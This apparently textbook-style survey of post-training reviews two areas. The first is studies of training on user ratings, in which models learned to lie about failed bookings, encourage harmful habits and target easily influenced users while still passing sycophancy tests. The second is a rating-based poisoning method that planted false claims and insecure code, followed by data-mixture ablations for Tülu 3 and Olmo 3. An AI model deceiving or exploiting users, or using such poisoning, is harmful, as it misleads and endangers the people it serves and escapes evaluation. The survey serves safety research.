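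### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users in four settings:

- therapy talk, where users describe a problem such as gambling and want encouragement to continue
- booking, where the booking tool fails but users can't see the error message
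- advice, where users ask whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking
- politics, where users' questions reveal their own views

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, and a small language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

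They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only single answers marked as good or bad, which is what thumbs ratings provide. With $\rho(y)$ as the log-ratio from DPO, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\rho(y)-z_0]\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model overall. Training makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. The formula doesn't include the user's reason for the rating.

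The original model gave few harmful answers, but it gave more within a few rounds. In therapy conversations it encouraged drug use and theft, and it told a pharmacist that her plan to sell medication from work to pay for gambling was clever. It claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks when users asked for advice, and agreed with even extreme political views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behavior.

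### Why 2% of users can be enough

In these first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. For therapy conversations, the researchers then made most users reward good advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user, which described the easily influenced ones as gullible or overly dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the trained chatbot encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else suitable advice.

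A model that can't tell users apart would gain little from harmful encouragement. Suppose this behaviour raises the rating by $g$ with an easily influenced user and lowers it by $l$ with anyone else. If 2% of users are easily influenced, it raises the average rating only if $0.02g > 0.98l$, so the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. Once the model can tell which users will reward the behaviour, it can avoid the loss by limiting the behaviour to them, and any gain then raises the average.

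Training on only the best-rated conversations also overrepresents a minority of users. The researchers sampled 160 conversations at a time and kept the ten with the highest ratings. About three of the 160 would involve an easily influenced user, and if all three reached the top ten, 2% of users would supply 30% of the positive examples. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users probably overrepresent some minorities too, because so few people click them.

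In runs where half the users were easily influenced, the model learned to target them even when the notes differed only in favourite colour, red or blue. When the opening messages were identical too, the model had to work out the type of user during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily influenced users and 20% of those with others.

### What the tests and filters missed

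Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training had rewarded bad behaviour, and when only 2% had, there was no difference from the original model. The test questions don't include the notes that trigger the behaviour. An average over real conversations would hardly be better at detecting it, since a model that harmed all of the 2% would still behave well with the other 98% of users.

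Mixing in existing preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness improved the model's benchmark scores, but it reduced harmful behaviour in therapy talk only a little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

Filtering with a judge, GPT-4o-mini, worked better, but unevenly. The judge removed conversations it considered harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge let much of this through, although its instructions warned that users couldn't see the errors. In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by training on the borderline ones that remained. Those answers presumably leaned towards approval, and training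 strengthened that tendency.

### How well this carries over to real users

Williams and colleagues assume that easily influenced users exist. In therapy talk, for example, they instructed the simulated user to want approval for overspending. The booking tool also failed every time, which no real company would tolerate for long. They acknowledge such limits and argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users rate responses this way.

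Ratings of Anthropic's Claude give that assumption some support. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the assistant risks weakening a user's judgement, and found that users rated them more favourably than average. These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

The training method also matters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO to rerun three of the settings with 11 older models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, making half the users easily influenced. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, so it can strengthen a harmful answer only if the model already gives such answers to that prompt fairly often. KTO on the best of 160 conversations can learn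 from a single rare harmful answer.

Larger models exploited users less in therapy talk, where the correlation between size and harm was −0.84, but more in the advice and politics settings, where it was 0.81 and 0.72. Most existing safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful, but a sycophancy benchmark did in the advice setting, where models with better scores did less harm.

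### One user's ratings and a fictional animal

The second study, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), examines how an ordinary user could do harm using only prompts and ratings. The user can't write the model's answers, but can prompt it so that it sometimes makes a false statement, then give that statement a thumbs-up.

The researchers simulated such a user's data and mixed it with examples from UltraFeedback, which stood in for everyone else's ratings. The main experiments used 2,000 examples, of which 10% were altered, and the main model was Zephyr. The targets were an invented African animal called a wag, false financial news, and code that skips a security check when it contacts a website. These are the shares of answers with the planted content after training:

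| Target | Method | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional animal | KTO | 51–65% | hardly any |
| Fictional animal | DPO | 11% | 5% |
| False financial news | KTO | 81% | hardly any |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the false statement about wags 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. Scores on a shortened version of MMLU stayed about the same throughout, which is expected because the test has no questions about wags.

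On multiple choice, the effects under DPO are far weaker than those under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. Their wording makes it unclear whether the 11% for DPO is the final rate or the increase, but either would be well below the rise of 46 to 60 percentage points under KTO.

The multiple-choice results also overstate what the model learned about wags. Choosing between two statements is easier than producing a false one unprompted, and the KTO-trained model mostly answered as it had before when asked an open question about what a wag is. With 10,000 examples, half of them altered, 16% of its open answers contained the false claim. The open-ended runs used a lower learning rate and more passes over the data, so the question format may not explain the whole gap.

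Insecure code is the more worrying result because it appeared in ordinary answers. The model could already write such code, so the ratings only had to make it more common, whereas a new fact has to replace what the model would otherwise say.

Adding ordinary examples gave little protection. With 100 altered examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the altered examples all shift the model in the same direction, while the ordinary examples are about other things and don't counteract this.

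### What a company's pipeline would change

Neither study used the full pipeline of a large company. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta built for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It filters conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicate prompts, and limits each character to 3% of the data. It then samples the rest to keep languages, topics and conversation lengths representative. Paid annotators supply the main reward signal, because Meta found user signals noisy even after filtering. In the end, Meta used predictions of thumbs-up clicks and continued conversations only to help select answers for further training.

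Such a pipeline would make the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* much harder. Removing similar prompts would eliminate many of the attacker's ratings, because hundreds of ratings about the same few claims look alike. If a company also trains on only a 1% sample of its ratings, an attacker needs to submit about 10,000 to get 100 into the training data. A per-user limit would help only if it were strict. OpenAI's old limit of 200 prompts per customer for InstructGPT would have allowed as many examples as Hillel and colleagues altered.

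OpenAI and Meta also used ratings to train reward models, which can't reward answers about wags if the chatbot never mentions them. An attacker would probably have more success encouraging something the model already does occasionally, such as writing insecure code. A small developer that trains directly on raw ratings is more vulnerable.

These steps do much less about the risk that Williams and colleagues describe. Easily influenced users are real people who rate honestly, and their conversations are varied and spread over many accounts, so filters for duplicates or fraud are unlikely to remove them. Paid annotators help because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. But Meta judges new versions by how much people use them, and answers that endorse a bad habit can keep a user chatting. For a large company,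 the risk from easily influenced users seems the more realistic of the two.

### Defences against false ratings

Hillel and colleagues didn't test a defence. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose one that limits the damage from swapped labels without having to find them. They analyse simple models in which a weighted sum of features determines each answer's probability. For one pair, let $v$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and $z$ the DPO margin. The gradient is $\beta(\sigma(z)-1)v$. Swapping the labels reverses the signs of $v$ and $z$, which turns the gradient into $\beta\sigma(z)v$. The difference is

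$$\beta\sigma(z)v-\beta(\sigma(z)-1)v=\beta v$$

This score doesn't depend on the model's current weights, so a developer can calculate before training how much harm each pair would do if its label were wrong. The developer then removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores or gives them less weight. Suppose up to 200 of 2,000 pairs have wrong labels. After the developer removes the 200 pairs with the highest scores, at most 200 of the remaining 1,800 have wrong labels, and together they can shift the average gradient by no more than a ninth of the highest remaining score.

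The method discards the pairs whose answers differ most, even though many of these may be honestly labeled and informative. The guarantees cover only the simple models, though the researchers also ran preliminary experiments with small nonlinear ones.

Another defence is to estimate how reliable each rater is. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) does this for Community Notes, in which users of the social network X rate one another's fact-checks. The researchers corrupted the ratings of 1,000 of the 172,780 active raters, making some follow a political side, some random and some always positive. The method gave honest raters higher reliability estimates than corrupted ones in about 96% of comparisons. It works because many people rate the same note. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so there are far fewer ratings to compare.

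An unusual rater may also have unusual needs, and a filter that removes outliers would discard their feedback. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which the average hides a minority's preferences. In its method, an AI model predicts most people's preferences, and the developer spends a limited budget on human labels for people whose preferences the model predicts badly.

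In one setting, the value of a label is proportional to $(U+0.5)^{-6}$, where $U$ measures how well the data represents that person. If $U$ is 0.5 for one person and 0.7 for another, the same improvement counts about three times as much for the first person. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the method closed 75–86% of the gap in average preference prediction between data labelled only by AI and data labelled only by humans. The people in this experiment were synthetic profiles.

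*Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) shows that whoever assigns raters to items can also steer what a model learns, even when the raters are honest, so checking raters for honesty isn't enough to prevent this.

### Personalization

A developer can also let each user's ratings shape only that user's answers. This lowers the risk that a false rating affects everyone, but raises the risk of exploitation, because the model adapts to whatever one person rewards and nobody else's ratings counteract it. Williams and colleagues expect the effects they found to get worse if each user has a separately trained adapter. A safety test would then reveal the problem only if it used that user's profile.

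Two methods from October 2026 avoid this by limiting what feedback can change. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes a method that uses a student's choices between pairs of answers to select from six fixed teaching styles, such as worked examples or guiding questions. On new simulated students, the method removed 44–48% of the avoidable loss from showing styles at random. It starts from a guess based on earlier users, so a large group of fake students could still affect which styles newcomers see first.

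In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train a few adapters in advance for behaviours such as a warm tone or a concise answer. A separate classifier then chooses among them for each request, without any training on the individual user.

With either method, a user's feedback can select only behaviour that the developer has had a chance to test. This protection is incomplete if the chatbot also keeps notes about the user. In Meta's study of sycophancy, a matching profile in the prompt was enough to increase inappropriate agreement.

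## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: mixing sources and measuring the difference

A pipeline like Meta's combines so many kinds of data that outsiders can't tell what any one of them contributed. To measure a source's contribution, a developer has to train the same model with and without it, and few companies publish such results. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes its data, code and tests along with its models, so its recipes are the best place to look for these comparisons.

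### What went into Tülu 3

Ai2 released Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1, in November 2024. *Tülu 3* (2024) lists 939,344 examples for SFT:

| Source | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New requests written from invented personas | 284,919 | 30% |
| Public mathematics and code sets | 221,588 | 24% |
| Safety sets | 110,983 | 12% |
| FLAN, science and tables | 104,982 | 11% |
| WildChat (real users' chats with GPT-4) | 100,000 | 11% |
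| Aya (many languages) | 100,000 | 11% |
| OpenAssistant and No Robots (written by people) | 16,632 | 2% |
| Questions about the model itself | 240 | under 0.1% |

The persona method addresses the lack of variety that hurt Self-Instruct. A model asked for a thousand algebra problems soon repeats itself, so the team gave each prompt a short description of a different person, drawn from a public collection of about 250,000. A beekeeper who sells at markets, for example, might lead to a problem about jars and prices. GPT-4o wrote the requests and most of the answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs.

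About 30,000 of the persona requests contain a constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit. The team took its 25 types of constraint from IFEval, the test of this skill, so the training data uses the same types of constraint as the test.

### Removing the test questions

The team checked its training data for overlap with its tests by looking for runs of eight tokens that appear in both. A token in a test question counts as matched if it lies in such a run, and the question counts as contaminated if more than half of its tokens match a single training example.

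In a 20-word question where each word counts as one token, changing only the tenth word leaves the nine words before it and the ten after it matching, so the overlap is 95% and the check catches the copy. Changing the eighth and sixteenth words leaves no run of eight matching words, so the overlap is zero and the check misses the question even though it is only lightly paraphrased.

Even so, it found that Evol CodeAlpaca, a popular set of programming examples, overlapped with about 70% of the questions in the programming test HumanEval, and that a mathematics set overlapped with 18% of the MATH test. The team removed the matching examples and published the cleaned versions. WildChat overlapped with tests of jailbreak prompts, probably because users copy such prompts from one another.

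*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a refined version of the same tool that ignores matches on stock phrases. In mathematics, it also ignores matches made up mostly of single symbols, since unrelated problems can easily share those.

### What happened when a source was missing

The Tülu 3 team retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without one source at a time. AlpacaEval 2 measures chat, with a model as judge, and the last column averages twelve scores:

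| SFT data | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 | 60.1 |
| Without WildChat | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 | 58.9 |
| Without safety data | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 58.0 |
| Without persona data | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 | 58.6 |
| Without mathematics data | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 | 58.2 |

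The averages all fell by one or two points, but for different reasons. Removing the safety data lowered the safety score and hardly changed the others. Removing WildChat lowered the chat score by two fifths and most of the other scores slightly.

The persona data raised the model's average score only because of IFEval. Over the other eleven scores, the model averaged 58.9 with the data and 59.0 without it. Most of the persona requests, about 220,000, are mathematics problems, yet leaving out all the persona data lowered the MATH score by only 1.4 points and did not lower the GSM8K score. The other mathematics sets apparently covered the same material.

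The persona data raised the IFEval score by 19 points but brought no improvement on IFEval-OOD, a second test the team had built with other kinds of constraints. So the model had learned the 25 types of constraint it practised, not a general ability to follow precise instructions. Checking for matching runs of eight tokens would not reveal this, because the requests themselves were new.

Small differences in the table mean little. *Tülu 3* reports that SFT scores vary noticeably with the random seed alone. Each removal also made the dataset smaller, but losing 100,000 examples is unlikely to explain the drop in chat scores when WildChat was removed.

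### Olmo 3: longer answers, fewer chats

A year later, on 20 November 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3, which it had also pretrained. It trained the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, on about 2.27 million SFT examples, about two thirds of which were mathematics and code. WildChat's share fell from 11% in Tülu 3 to under 4%, although the number of chats was only slightly smaller.

The team also changed teachers, using open-weight models that write out their reasoning for nearly all the new answers. QwQ-32B answered prompts on mathematics, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek-R1 handled chat and safety. Programs checked some of the results by running code against tests written by GPT-4.1 and by verifying that answers met each constraint in their instructions. Filters also removed reasoning with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values. They removed mentions of other developers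 too, to keep the student model from picking up a teacher's name.

This time the team measured sources by adding them. It began with 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, which are all mathematics, code and science, and added up to 100,000 from one other source:

| Training data | MATH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts3 only | 74.6 | 35.4 | 19.0 | 35.7 | 39.2 |
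| + WildChat and OpenAssistant | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
| + persona instructions | 74.5 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| + safety data | 74.2 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| + SYNTHETIC-2 (verified reasoning) | 82.0 | 39.6 | 26.9 | 53.4 | 47.3 |

Adding real chats doubled the AlpacaEval score. Adding safety data, which isn't meant to teach conversation, produced most of the same gain, probably because a mixture made up only of exam-style problems has so few ordinary requests that almost any will help. Three of the four additions lowered the programming score, and the persona instructions lowered it by more than ten points.

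The team says it kept part of every dataset because each generally helped on at least one test. That standard is easy to meet. When the team replaced the code in the base mixture with Nvidia's Nemotron code, eight of the nine scores fell. Only GPQA rose, by two points, and it is the noisiest test in the suite, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs of the same model. The final mixture still included 113,777 examples of Nemotron code.

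An SFT score is also only an intermediate result. According to Interconnects, Apple measured the effect of each data source by slightly raising and lowering its share and retraining, and found that the best model after SFT was not the best after reinforcement learning. The tables above could therefore understate or overstate how much a source matters later in training.

Later training stages can also matter more than the choice of data. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), the December update, Olmo 3.1 Think, had 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, with extra passes over the same prompts. Its score on IFBench, a newer test of following unfamiliar constraints, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

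### Smaller mixtures, and the same requests with other answers

Tülu 3's data and SmolTalk, the mixture behind Hugging Face's SmolLM2, soon became standard choices for post-training. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) used a language model to label every example in the two datasets by task and quality, then kept highly rated examples while monitoring the balance of tasks. The resulting mixture, TuluTalk, has 808,000 examples, about 14% fewer than Tülu 3's.

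| SFT data | Llama student | SmolLM student |
|---|---|---|
| TuluTalk | 51.62 | 35.89 |
| SmolTalk | 51.38 | 35.49 |
| Tülu 3 | 50.32 | 35.16 |
| Orca | 47.72 | 32.42 |

TuluTalk scored highest with both student models, beating SmolTalk by 0.24 and 0.40 points. These margins are too small to show that the selection improved the data, but the results suggest that a developer can drop much of these mixtures without hurting performance.

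A 2026 comparison helps to separate requests from answers, which most tests of whole datasets can't do. Ichinose and colleagues trained the same two pretrained models on several public datasets and on new ones of their own. LMSYS-Chat-1M, like WildChat, holds requests from real users, and three of the datasets pair its requests with different teachers. The scores are from WildBench, with GPT-4o as judge:

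| Requests from | Answers from | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat users | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 778,380 | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 70B (Magpie) | Llama 3 70B | 299,912 | 26.9 | 42.9 |
| LMSYS users | Llama 3.1 405B | 453,737 | 30.9 | 42.1 |
| LMSYS users | Gemma 2 27B | 453,861 | 36.2 | 46.8 |
| LMSYS users | Gemma 3 27B | 250,333 | 48.3 | 60.5 |

WildChat came last, although it is the largest dataset and its requests are real. With requests from the other group of users, the score depended heavily on which model answered them, and the newest teacher did best with the fewest examples. So WildChat probably came last because its answers are old. This supports the Olmo team's decision to keep the users' requests and generate new answers. Gemma 2 also beat a model fifteen times its size as a teacher, though the larger model did better on MT-Bench.

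Filtering answers with a judge model brought small gains on two of three benchmarks. Ichinose and colleagues had each of three teachers write five answers per request and kept the one that gpt-oss-120b rated highest. Compared with taking a single answer, this raised the WildBench score in seven of nine teacher-student pairs, with an average gain of 1.3 points over all nine. The AlpacaEval win rate rose in eight of nine, by 1.1 points on average, but the MT-Bench score fell in seven. MT-Bench has only 80 dialogues, so that fall is weak evidence of harm.

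*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses Olmo 3's instruction and preference data unchanged to train the chat version of an open model with a different architecture. For the reasoning version, it adds tool-calling examples, each repeated three times.

### Which preference data works best

For preference data, the widest controlled comparison is slightly older than Tülu 3. Ivison and colleagues, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), took one model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, and trained it with DPO on one public dataset after another. These are some of the results, with an average over six groups of tests:

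| Preference data | Who judged | Pairs | Instruction-following | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.2 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, aspect scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 52.8 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 51.1 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 47.8 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | hired workers | 158,530 | 45.4 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
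| HelpSteer | hired workers | 9,270 | 45.2 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | visitors | 20,465 | 50.8 | 67.3 | 54.7 |

In the table, model judges rank first, hired people second and the public last. The public ranks last only because of the safety column. Without it, the Arena data averages 52.2, ahead of both hired-worker sets at 51.1. Visitors to the Arena probably vote against refusals, and the model learned to refuse less. A developer could use those votes and get safety from somewhere else.

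The datasets also differ in their prompts, their size and the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 judges better than people do. UltraFeedback's answers come from 17 models, an unusually wide range. GPT-4 also scores some of the instruction-following tests, which favours data labelled by GPT-4.

How much a dataset helps also depends a little on the training method. Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, which uses a separate reward model, on datasets of up to 60,908 pairs, and PPO did better on every one. Pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange improved the model only when it was trained with PPO. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on code and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

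Tülu 3's own preference pairs follow UltraFeedback's method, with GPT-4o as the judge. The main addition was on-policy data, meaning answers from Tülu 3's SFT model, which were compared with answers from other models. The team found that including these on-policy answers gave a higher average score than using other models' answers alone. More prompts also helped, but more pairs for the same prompts did not. The choice of judge made little difference.

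On-policy preference pairs must be generated again for each new model because they include that model's own answers. When Ai2 applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own base model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), it could reuse the prompts but needed new answers from that model for preference tuning.

### Delta learning: pairs without a judge

Olmo 3 Think uses neither a judge nor on-policy answers. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes how Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer to each prompt and Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared the two answers, and the larger model's was assumed to be better, which will be true of most pairs.

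The Olmo team first used the larger model's answers for more SFT, which made their own model worse. The same kind of answers helped when paired with much poorer ones for DPO. From the SFT stage to the DPO stage, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench and from 57.6 to 62.7 on AIME 2025, but lost two points each on MATH and IFEval.

The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng et al., 2025), which showed that preference training can work even when the preferred answers are weak. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on pairs of answers from two smaller models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. On 11 tests, the result matched Tülu 3's own preference training, which used a GPT-4o judge and much stronger answers. The paper also cites earlier work in which training on pairs of wrong answers, one closer to the truth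 than the other, improved a model.

It seems odd that a model can learn from answers worse than its own. A simplified model shows how. Describe each answer by a list of features $\phi(y)$, such as whether it checks its result, and let a weighted sum of the features determine the answer's probability. One step of SFT on the preferred answer $y_w$ then changes the weights in the direction

$$\phi(y_w) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\phi(y)]$$

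The second term is the student's own average. SFT therefore pulls the student towards the teacher, even when the teacher is behind. DPO uses the difference between two such gradients, one for each answer in the pair, and the student's average cancels:

$$\phi(y_w) - \phi(y_l)$$

Suppose the student checks its result in 60% of solutions, the larger teacher in 50% and the smaller one in 10%. SFT on the larger teacher's solutions makes the student check less often, in proportion to 50 − 60 = −10. DPO trains on the difference between the teachers, so it makes the student check more often, in proportion to 50 − 10 = +40, even though both teachers check less often than it does. Habits and mistakes that the two teachers share cancel out, which is an advantage of taking both from one model family.

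The same calculation shows two risks. The student learns every difference between the teachers, whether or not it is an improvement. If the larger teacher also writes longer answers or sounds more confident, DPO will strengthen those traits too. The direction of training also doesn't depend on the student's own level, so only the reference model and the length of training limit how far the student moves.

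Ai2 combined this method with others. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which studies 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, describes the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used for the ordinary chat version. They use the same pool of prompts, but Ai2 added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. A larger model is a less dependable guide to what people want for tone or tact than for mathematics.

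A difference between models can also improve instruction data. In the method that Ichinose and colleagues propose, called CoDIT, the teacher chooses each token $v$ by how much its post-training raised that token's probability:

$$s(v) = \log P_{\text{post}}(v) - \log P_{\text{pre}}(v)$$

Suppose the post-trained teacher gives a plain continuation a probability of 60% and the start of a list 30%, while its pretrained version gives them 60% and 3%. The difference in log probability is 0 for the plain continuation and 2.3 for the list, so the teacher starts the list. A second rule excludes tokens to which the post-trained teacher gives a low probability, because the difference alone can favour nonsense.

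In all nine pairs, students trained on these answers scored higher on WildBench than students trained on the same teacher's ordinary answers, by 3.6 points on average. But gpt-oss-120b rated the two sets of answers about equally good. As with delta learning, grading each answer would not have predicted which data worked better. Some of the gain probably comes from length or style. With Gemma 3 as the teacher and Llama as the student, the win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 76% to 52% after correcting for length.
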